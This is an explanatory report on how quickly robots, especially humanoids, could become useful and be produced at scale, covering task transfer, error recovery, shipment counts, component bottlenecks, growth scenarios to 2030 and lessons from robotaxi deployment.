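Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can make up for some of this by working longer hours. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day does five hours' worth of human work, which may be worth paying for if the robot is cheap enough. Speed matters even less at home, where few people would mind if folding the laundry took all afternoon while they were out.

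The larger problem is transfer, a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. Vulcan needs relatively little transfer because Amazon controls the building it works in, but a home robot needs a great deal because people buy new pans, move the furniture and leave the dishwasher half full. Physical Intelligence's robot has turned a key in a door and in a lockbox, but the company has not shown it opening any other lock. If every new lock takes several hours of demonstrations, it would be easier for the owner to unlock the door.

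In simulated tests, robot models can fail when a familiar task changes slightly. Several models score 97% or more on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for a robot arm. But when researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, two models that had scored above 90%, OpenVLA and π0, fell to 0%. The newer π0.5 did better but scored only 38% on one group of tasks. In another study, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the instruction. They had apparently learned where to reach in a familiar scene.

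Homes usually change in several ways at once. A kitchen in the evening might have dim light, a different tablecloth and a mug behind a cereal box. *VLA-GAUGE* (October 2026) cites experiments in which a model handled changes one at a time but failed when they were combined.

Transfer is improving nonetheless. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from around 104 homes, and it could then tidy bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it often needed more than one try. The company's later π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training included no laundry data from those arms. It succeeded as often as skilled human operators who were using the arms for the first time. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (July 2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world data, ten times as much as π0 had. The model scored 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a simulated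 set of household tasks, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best. Its largest gain was on combinations of tasks that were absent from its training. This is progress since Epoch AI's assessment, but the model still fails more than two in five attempts.

More data may be an expensive way to close the gap. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. By that estimate, a skill that takes nine hours of demonstrations on one table would need 90 hours after one step and 900 after two. A general model can spread the cost of collecting data over many skills, which is the main commercial argument for building one. For now, it is still normal to adapt a model to each job. Physical Intelligence opened a service in October 2026 that has customers upload their own data and fine-tune a model for their own robots.

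### Long chores and recovery from mistakes

Small error rates compound over a household chore as they do over a phone booking, and a chore often has more steps. Suppose clearing a table and loading the dishwasher takes 20 steps, and a single failed step ruins the chore. A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95%, it finishes 36% of the time. To finish 99 times out of 100, it would need to succeed at about 99.95% of steps.

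A robot that can recover from its mistakes finishes the chore much more often. If a robot with a 95% chance of success per step can detect and undo 80% of its failures, and retries each of those steps once with the same chance of success, its reliability rises to 98.8% per step (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95). It then finishes the chore 79% of the time instead of 36%. With the same ability to recover, the robot that started at 99% per step finishes 96% of the time.

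Developers may therefore gain more from teaching a robot to notice mistakes than from perfecting each movement. Figure's humanoid occasionally struggled with a package during its hour on the conveyor but carried on without long interruptions. However, a robot can recover only from reversible mistakes. It can pick up a dropped sponge but not fix a shattered wine glass or a burnt omelette. This is one reason Rivière and Denain regard cooking as especially hard.

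### Does dexterity require a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, first at MIT and then at several companies, doubts that more of the same data will be enough. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* focuses on humanoids trained mainly on video of people using their hands. Figure announced in 2025 that it would teach its robots from everyday human video, and Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts or picked things up.

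Brooks argues that systems that recognise speech and images learned from large datasets, but only after engineers had prepared the data in ways that kept the important information. The engineers could do this because people had spent a century learning to record and transmit sound and pictures. No comparable technology exists for recording touch and playing it back, yet human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and muscles and tendons also sense force. Video captures none of these signals, so Brooks concludes that a model trained on it is learning from the wrong data.

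He illustrates this with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. The experiment shows that touch is very useful, but she did light the match, and many robot tasks already involve a slowdown at least as large. However, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, which a robot with only cameras can't do.

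Brooks's colleague Holson, whose criticisms of robot training data Brooks quotes at length, gives the best reply. Holson had designed some of his challenges to require a sense of force, then learned on a visit to Physical Intelligence that its robots had none. The model can instead infer force from how objects bend in images from cameras on the robots' wrists. When a robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the images show the knife flexing and the bread sinking under it. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers.

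This weakens the claim that robots need touch sensors for delicate work, but much of Brooks's argument still holds. Physical Intelligence trained its robot on these tasks mainly by having people steer it, so the recorded movements already suited its grippers. A video of a human hand doesn't provide the forces or movements that a robot's hand would need. The robot also succeeded only 52% of the time on average, and nobody knows how much touch sensors would have helped. The most useful test would compare the same robot on the same tasks with and without them.

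1X has given its NEO robot new hands with touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Hardware also imposes limits that training cannot remove. Physical Intelligence's gripper, for example, was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

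Researchers at Physical Intelligence argue that limited intelligence has held robots back more than limited hardware, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Sequoia has invested in the company. Brooks also has a financial interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for funding. The evidence so far favours the researchers for the household jobs people most want done, such as laundry and tidying, but Brooks's argument is stronger for fine assembly in factories.

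### Robots in daily use, and the people behind them

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a 2026 engineering congress agreed that a working prototype may not be ready for deployment. Humanoids show how wide this gap can be. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), citing a company filing, reports that Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the field, had three robots at its best-known customer and earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that only a few thousand of the humanoids installed in 2025 are actually working, and that buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

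NEO, made by 1X, is the most prominent attempt to put a humanoid in ordinary homes. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X has started full production at a factory in California and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The company does not appear to have published how many had reached homes by early December. The start-up Tuesday Labs is taking deposits for a similarly priced rival, but *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the company expects to deliver in 2028 or later and still has to redesign much of the hardware.

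Early owners of NEO, 1X's home robot, are buying a machine that relies heavily on people. It is supposed to open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the start. For a chore it has not learned, the owner books a 1X employee to steer it remotely, which also produces training data, according to The Robot Report. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO around the opening of preorders in 2025, the robot was slow and error-prone and did nothing autonomously, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. A year later, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. 1X has not said what share of chores its operators perform.

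Owners also have to accept that a stranger may look around their home through the robot's cameras. 1X lets owners mark rooms the robot must not enter and can blur people's faces.

Commercial robots need less help. A laundry robot that Physical Intelligence and Weave Robotics ran at a cleaning business worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If a person has to steer each robot for the remaining 8%, one operator could look after at most 12 robots, and fewer in practice because several will sometimes need help at once. Another Physical Intelligence partner, which uses the same model to pack orders, employs a "remote intervention team" to provide this help.

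The same calculation is much less favourable for a home robot that needs an operator for most chores. 1X's operators work in the United States. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, 25 hours of teleoperation would use up a customer's monthly fee, leaving nothing to pay for the robot. The company can afford this for a small number of early customers whose homes provide training data. To serve many more at that price, it will need NEO to do most of the work unaided.

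## How fast could the number of robots grow?

Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from about 19,100 worldwide to more than 40,000 from China alone. Most buyers wanted the robots for shows, teaching, research or recording training data, so these figures are weak evidence of how many robots people would buy to do ordinary work. The number of robots in 2030 depends less on which count is right than on how long the growth lasts. That will depend first on whether robots become useful, and then on how quickly companies can build factories and obtain a few precision components.

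### Five counts of the same six months

Three market research firms count humanoid robot shipments worldwide. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000. In August, two Chinese industry bodies published higher figures for Chinese makers alone. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claims more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 claims more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

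| Research firm | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | 9,700 | over 7,000 | 5,000 to 6,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | 8,600 | 5,000 | about 11,000 | nearly 25,000 |

The firms report roughly the same number of robots for the two largest makers, AgiBot of Shanghai and Unitree of Hangzhou. IDC's total is higher because it counts about twice as many robots from the other makers.

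Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a humanoid. IDC (2026) lists wheeled humanoids among the fastest-growing kinds, and Galbot, which Counterpoint ranks as the third-largest maker, sells a two-armed robot on wheels. According to 何's *宇树人形机器人下线1.8万台，但上半年被智元反超* (2026), Unitree leaves wheeled models out of its own production total. 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技人形机器人累计下线约18000台，2026上半年全球市占率31%* (2026) reports that Unitree's cumulative output rose by 7,000 between May and August, but this compares a May figure for the G1 model alone with an August figure for all of Unitree's two-legged robots.

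It matters less whether a firm counts a robot when it builds, ships or sells it. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The highest figure is only about 10% above the lowest. The gap may be wider at companies that keep many robots for themselves. Morgan Stanley does not count robots made for prototypes, trials or internal use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

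None of this easily explains the gap between 22,000 and 40,000. Even with Counterpoint's high figures for AgiBot and Unitree, the other Chinese makers would have had to ship more than 23,000 robots to reach 40,000, about four times as many as Counterpoint found. The Committee of 100 did not disclose how it counted, as 廖 points out, and an industry body has an interest in reporting a large number. The research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 seems a better starting point.

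### Who buys humanoids

According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the shipments were for either entertainment and performance or research and data production. Another 19% went to jobs such as greeting and guiding customers. Factories took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots worldwide. IDC's figures are similar, with about 69% going to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

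Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, classes more than 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial". The firms may be describing much the same robots, because "commercial" could include humanoids that companies rent out to dance at openings. AgiBot's small X2 is popular in China's rental market for such performances. Counterpoint's more detailed categories are therefore a better guide to how many humanoids do manual work.

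Global shipments of humanoid robots kept rising in the third quarter, when Counterpoint counted more than 16,000, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the increase came from robots that serve consumers in parks, shops and other public places.

Buyers who want robots for data production use them to record demonstrations that train other robots. This demand could support growth for some years, but only as long as investors expect the training to pay off. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* attributes growth in 2025 largely to supply, and warns that purchases for exploration and testing are nearing a limit. The firm expects mergers and failures from 2027 among makers that expanded before they had proven demand.

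UBTECH, a Chinese company that sells humanoid robots mainly to factories, has to find buyers soon to meet its 2026 target. It has raised that target for its Walker S robots from between 2,000 and 3,000 to 5,000. But it sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year, according to 中财网's *人形机器人中报爆发 宇树优必选订单翻倍放量* (2026), so it would need to ship about 4,000 in the second half. By the end of 2025 it could build more than 6,000 humanoids a year, so its factories could probably manage that if customers want the robots.

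### Five kinds of robot, growing at different speeds

In their April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of five kinds the world built in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022. The last column shows their doubling times as yearly growth.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4-fold |
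| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09-fold |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29-fold |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22-fold |

Their figure for humanoids is in the middle of the published range. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 for 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and IDC counted about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026).

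Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because buyers use these robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have also undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Yet Smart Analytics Global's figures imply only about 37,000 quadrupeds in 2025, less than half of Epoch's estimate. As with humanoids, the estimates differ mostly on companies other than the market leader, Unitree, whose share works out at roughly 25,000 robots by one estimate and 32,000 by the other.

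Sales growth can also speed up again for established kinds of robots. Sales of robotic arms had been flat for a long time before China's factories expanded in the 2010s, and sales of robotic lawn mowers have recently grown by more than 300% a year.

Growth in humanoid output has slowed only a little since the study. Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026 and had counted 38,000 by the end of September. Growing from 16,000 to 50,000 in a year would mean doubling about every seven months.

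### Factories and gears

A sharp rise in output requires new factories. Denain and Rivière consider car assembly a good comparison for humanoid robots, and Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies usually need two years or more to build a new plant, but they could save time by converting an old one. Ford converted a large factory in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

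To estimate how much factory space it takes to build humanoids, Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, Agility Robotics' American plant. It covers about 6,500 square metres, and Agility hopes to build 10,000 robots a year there. If it reaches 60% of that target, it will build roughly one robot per square metre a year, about the same rate at which a car plant builds cars. At that rate, building 10 million humanoids a year would require some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would be needed to build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them.

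This calculation depends on a target that Agility is far from reaching. RoboFab builds between 150 and 500 robots a year, and at that rate 10 million humanoids would need at least 12 times as much space. But Agility has had few paying customers, so the low output is probably due more to weak demand than to the building's limits.

Components could become scarce before factory space does. A robot's motors spin fast but with little force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière's typical design includes six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal reducers, common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year:

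ceiling = yearly output ÷ number per robot = 3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids

Cycloidal reducers give the same ceiling, because the world makes about 2 million of them. Other components would allow more robots:

| Component | Humanoids a year that present output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
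| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the entire world supply, but other industries buy the same components. Better hands would lower the ceilings further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If a robot needed three times as many strain wave reducers as Epoch's typical design, current output would supply only about 330,000 robots. A simpler gripper avoids this problem and is adequate for much warehouse work.

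The supply of cameras, batteries and wiring is not a concern, because other industries already use them in enormous quantities. The computers that run the AI models may be harder to get. China is quickly developing its own supply of robot hardware, but its humanoid makers depend on the American company Nvidia for AI chips and software, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*.

Reducer makers can expand more easily than chip makers because they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily, often close to the robot makers they serve. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year.

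### What steady doubling would produce by 2030

From 16,000 humanoids in 2025, output in 2030 depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Five years allow ten doublings of six months each, five of 12 months, or just over three of 18 months:

| Doubling time | Output in 2030 | Total built, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16.4 million | 21.8 million |
| 12 months | 512,000 | 992,000 |
| 18 months | 161,000 | 393,000 |

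If robot output doubled every 18 months, makers would need only a third of the reducers that the world produces today. If it doubled every 12 months, they would need about as many as the world produces today, which should be manageable if supply has quadrupled by then. If it doubled every six months, output would pass 1 million robots in 2028, roughly the most that reducer supply is likely to allow that year, and reach 4.1 million in 2029, well above the limit expected even for 2030. Output is therefore very unlikely to keep doubling every six months until 2030 unless component makers expand much faster than they now plan.

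Small differences in the doubling time also change the result greatly. If output kept growing at the rate Counterpoint expects for 2026, it would reach about 4.8 million robots in 2030, less than a third of the result with a six-month doubling time. The research firms expect a sharper slowdown, with Smart Analytics Global forecasting 500,000 shipments in 2030 and IDC 750,000. Starting from Epoch's 2025 figure, those forecasts imply doubling times of 11 to 12 months.

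Fewer robots would be in service than had been built. If output doubled every 12 months and a third of the humanoids left service each year, about 765,000 of the 992,000 built would still be at work or on display at the end of 2030.

### If demand suddenly jumped

Growth could speed up if robots became able to do most manual work. Billions of people do physical jobs, so demand for robots would rise suddenly and by a large amount (a demand shock). To judge how quickly robot makers could respond, Denain and Rivière looked at similar past cases, in which war or another emergency forced industries to expand. Each ratio in the last column is growth after the shock divided by growth before it.

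| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |
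| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

They conclude that a shock multiplies yearly growth by about 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones. Quadrupeds have been growing 2.3-fold a year, so a shock in that range would raise their growth to between 3.2- and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling roughly every five to seven months.

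Robot production could grow faster or slower than the wartime comparisons suggest. A robot that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any product in the table. But wartime governments could order carmakers to build tanks, and few governments would order them to build robots in peacetime. Even with that authority and plenty of public money, the United States needed four years to build its synthetic rubber industry.

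Denain and Rivière then imagine a demand shock at the end of 2027, when they assume that makers are building 200,000 humanoids a year and the doubling time has lengthened to nine months. Three years of wartime growth would raise production to between 10 and 30 million a year. Their final estimates are lower because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for components. The same calculation with only two years of accelerated growth gives about 2.5 to 6 million a year, so the delay explains most of the difference.

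| Yearly rate of production at the end of 2030, after a shock at the end of 2027 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Reaching 5 million humanoids or more would require at least a tenfold increase in reducer output and several rounds of factory building, all finished on time. It would also require more torque sensors, position sensors and roller screws than the world now produces, though Denain and Rivière think their figures for these components may be too low.

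All of these numbers depend on a demand shock by the end of 2027, which would require robots that can do most manual tasks. With about a year left as of December 2026, that looks unlikely. The best warehouse systems are reliable, but robots still fail at many household chores. A more modest rise in demand from warehouses and laundries could come sooner. The figures are rates of production at the end of 2030. If production climbs to a rate of 3 million a year that December, makers will have built considerably fewer than 3 million robots during the year.

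### Could advanced AI shorten the wait?

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers carry out the expansion. Several writers expect more capable AI to make it much faster.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, bases his estimate on the car industry. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each comes to 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If carmakers could convert their capacity at 50% efficiency, they could make:

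135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests that the conversion might take less than five years. He calculates that without the car factories, growing from 10,000 robots to a billion would take about 17 years of annual doubling.

Todd makes clear that the estimate assumes robots can truly replace workers. It also assumes that carmakers give up most of their existing business and that a kilogram of car is equivalent to a kilogram of robot. The last assumption seems the weakest. A billion humanoids of Epoch's typical design would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times present output. Converting car assembly lines would do little to supply them. Todd acknowledges that a component could become the bottleneck and asks readers who know manufacturing for advice.

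One reader replied that supply chains limit factories more often than floor space does, which agrees with Epoch's findings. The reader also argued that a machine with so many precise joints would take 20 years to move from the laboratory to mass production. That looks too pessimistic, because AgiBot alone had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), though those robots don't yet have the dexterity or endurance that Todd's scenario requires.

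Todd also expects costs to fall by about 20% each time production doubles. Prices have fallen more slowly so far. According to Koetsier, IDC's average price dropped from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, while half-yearly shipments grew more than fivefold, which works out to a fall of about 9% per doubling. The comparison is rough, since prices differ from costs and buyers may have switched between small and large models.

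*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, describes a longer process in three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Next, robots replace those workers and build more robots and factories. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that, with present physical technology, such a system could copy itself about once a year. This estimate assumes that AI can do all the intellectual work and that robots can do the physical work throughout the supply chain, including in mines and component factories. In the last stage, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

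Robots that each built one copy of themselves a year would multiply more slowly than humanoid output is growing now. If manufacturers were building 200,000 robots a year at the end of 2027 and output then doubled annually, they would be building 1.6 million a year at the end of 2030, close to the bottom of Epoch's range. Self-copying would matter more in the 2030s, when it could sustain growth after manufacturers ran out of factories to convert and workers to hire.

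Robotic arms already help to make other robots, and Tesla and Figure plan to use robots on their own production lines, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. This will probably save little time at first. Epoch estimates that assembling 10 million humanoids a year would take at most 120,000 workers, and that they could be trained in the time it takes to build the factories. Robots would help more if they could speed up construction or make reducers.

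*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has the fastest build-up before 2030. In it, AI systems far more capable than people design new robots and direct the conversion of car factories. After about a year, the factories make roughly a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, which is slightly above the range Epoch considers plausible three years after a shock. If those robots resembled today's humanoids, reducer makers would have to raise output 24-fold in about a year. The scenario therefore depends on AI that is superhuman at engineering, owners and governments that let it reorganise whole industries, and a robot that is ready for production almost immediately.

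Advanced AI could shorten some of these delays. Chinese companies build the same kind of factory much faster than Western companies do, so much of the Western delay must come from permits, contractors and organisation. AI might help with planning and finding suppliers, though permits would still depend on officials. AI would have more trouble shortening the months builders need to install heavy equipment and test the line. It may also become very good at designing machines, and a better design could help by using fewer scarce components.

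AI might also make the robots useful in the first place. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR suspects that limited intelligence holds humanoids back more than their bodies do. If so, better software could quickly cause a surge in demand for them. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand themselves without people within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20.

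Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, the batteries and the parts that wear out. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He accepts that manufacturing follows fairly predictable trends once it gets going, but doubts that reliability does. He adds that experienced workers know a lot that nobody has written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that AI will learn it by trial and error. AgiBot, which has more experience than most, told Global Times that building a prototype, setting up a supply chain and maintaining robots over the long term are "entirely separate challenges".

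How long robots last greatly affects how many are available to work. Suppose makers deliver 3 million humanoids a year. If each lasts three years, as Todd assumes, the number in service levels off at 9 million. If each wears out after six months, the number never exceeds 1.5 million, because by then every new robot replaces a broken one.

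## What do self-driving cars and earlier technologies show about the delay before mass use?

Factories could soon build more robots than there is work for, so how fast robots spread also depends on how long it takes to turn a convincing demonstration into a dependable service. Self-driving cars are the best case study because they are robots that work among the public, and several companies have brought them to paying customers. Reaching those customers took 13 years from the first successful demonstrations in traffic. Six years later, driverless taxis (robotaxis) still operate only in selected cities.

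### Twenty predictions and one service

In 2005 a Stanford University car won a race across the Mojave Desert organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two years later six cars finished a DARPA course with junctions and other traffic. Google started its own project in 2009, and in 2015 it sent a blind man through Austin alone in a car without a steering wheel.

Executives then began to promise driverless cars within a few years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 such predictions, most for around 2020. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, even late. His standard is strict, because he doesn't count a car as driverless if it can call a person for help. But the executives had promised cars that needed no such help, and many people expected to own one.

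Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened the first paid driverless service for the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Its main American rival, General Motors' Cruise, started a regular service in central San Francisco. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not fully open about it. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and closed it in December 2024.

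Forecasters have since become more cautious. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) predicts that large robotaxi fleets will operate only in selected cities for the next decade. It also predicts that most new private cars will assist their drivers rather than replace them through 2035 and beyond. Self-driving trucks may spread sooner on long routes between depots, where the savings are clearer.

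### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo has about 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), and gives more than half a million paid rides a week, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf). The Chinese figures in the table come from Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and, for WeRide, from 虎嗅's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高* (2026). Tesla's figure comes from a public tracker cited in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari).

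| Operator | Vehicles | Date in 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | October | 15 US cities |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September | mainly large Chinese cities |
| WeRide | more than 1,800 | 31 July | more than 60 cities in 13 countries |
| Tesla | more than 1,300 | early December | mainly Texas and Florida |

These fleets total about 10,000 vehicles, though WeRide's may include some that are not taxis. Carmakers build roughly 9,000 ordinary cars a year for each of these vehicles. The table leaves out Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. It was in 30 cities by October, though only testing in some. Its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*), or about 1.6 million miles a week.

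Vehicle counts can mislead, as they do with humanoids. In November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,321 (IT之家, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026), but a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. About half of Tesla's were two-seat Cybercabs, which the public could then ride only in Austin. Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter, about seven times Tesla's best week up to late October (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026). Tesla started its service in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and its Austin fleet did not appear fully unsupervised until August 2026 (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026).

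### What held the cars back

Driving is easy most of the time. The difficulty lies in situations that a car meets once in thousands or millions of miles, and a company needs enormous distances to show that its cars can cope with them. If the cars have had no accidents of a given kind, a statistical rule of thumb gives the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that they have fewer than human drivers:

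distance needed ≈ 3 × human drivers' average distance between such accidents

About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, or one every 83 million miles. To show that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death, and any death would increase the distance needed. Waymo's total since 2020 passed 250 million miles only in 2026. Minor crashes are far more common, so a company can compare its rate of those much earlier.

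Rare events can also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a confirmation request. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts with fewer cars on the road.

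This reliance on people also raises costs. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three groups who support each Waymo: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to turn left instead of right, and gig workers who get about $20 to go and shut a door that a passenger left open. Brooks wrote in January that cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. Data from California's regulator suggest they need it much less often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, about four per 100 rides or one every 200 miles. The two figures may measure different things, because a car could ask for advice without stopping. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so Waymo's need for helpers is still growing with its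 mileage.

Each new city also takes preparation. Waymo maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there. For much of 2025, Brooks saw its cars driving around the San Francisco peninsula with people at the wheel, and that November the company announced driverless operation across the area.

The cost of self-driving taxis has fallen but remains a problem. Pony.ai cut the cost of materials for its self-driving equipment by 70% in its latest generation, and insuring one of its cars now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver. 虎嗅 reports that individual cars cover their own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Their revenue doesn't yet cover research or expansion into new cities, and Pony.ai and WeRide are still losing money, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter.

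The need for permits and a number of accidents have slowed the companies further. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties only in August 2026, and Tesla has concentrated on states with fewer restrictions. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 after several safety incidents. Drivers' unions have also opposed robotaxis in some places.

### Which of these delays await home robots

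Rare events will probably be a bigger problem in homes than on roads. Roads have lanes, signs and rules that nearly everyone follows, and a car's main controls are steering, power and brakes. A humanoid has dozens of joints, and every kitchen is different. One of Brooks's companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, but by mid-2026 he had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He describes the homes in videos of humanoids as film sets with wide, clear walkways.

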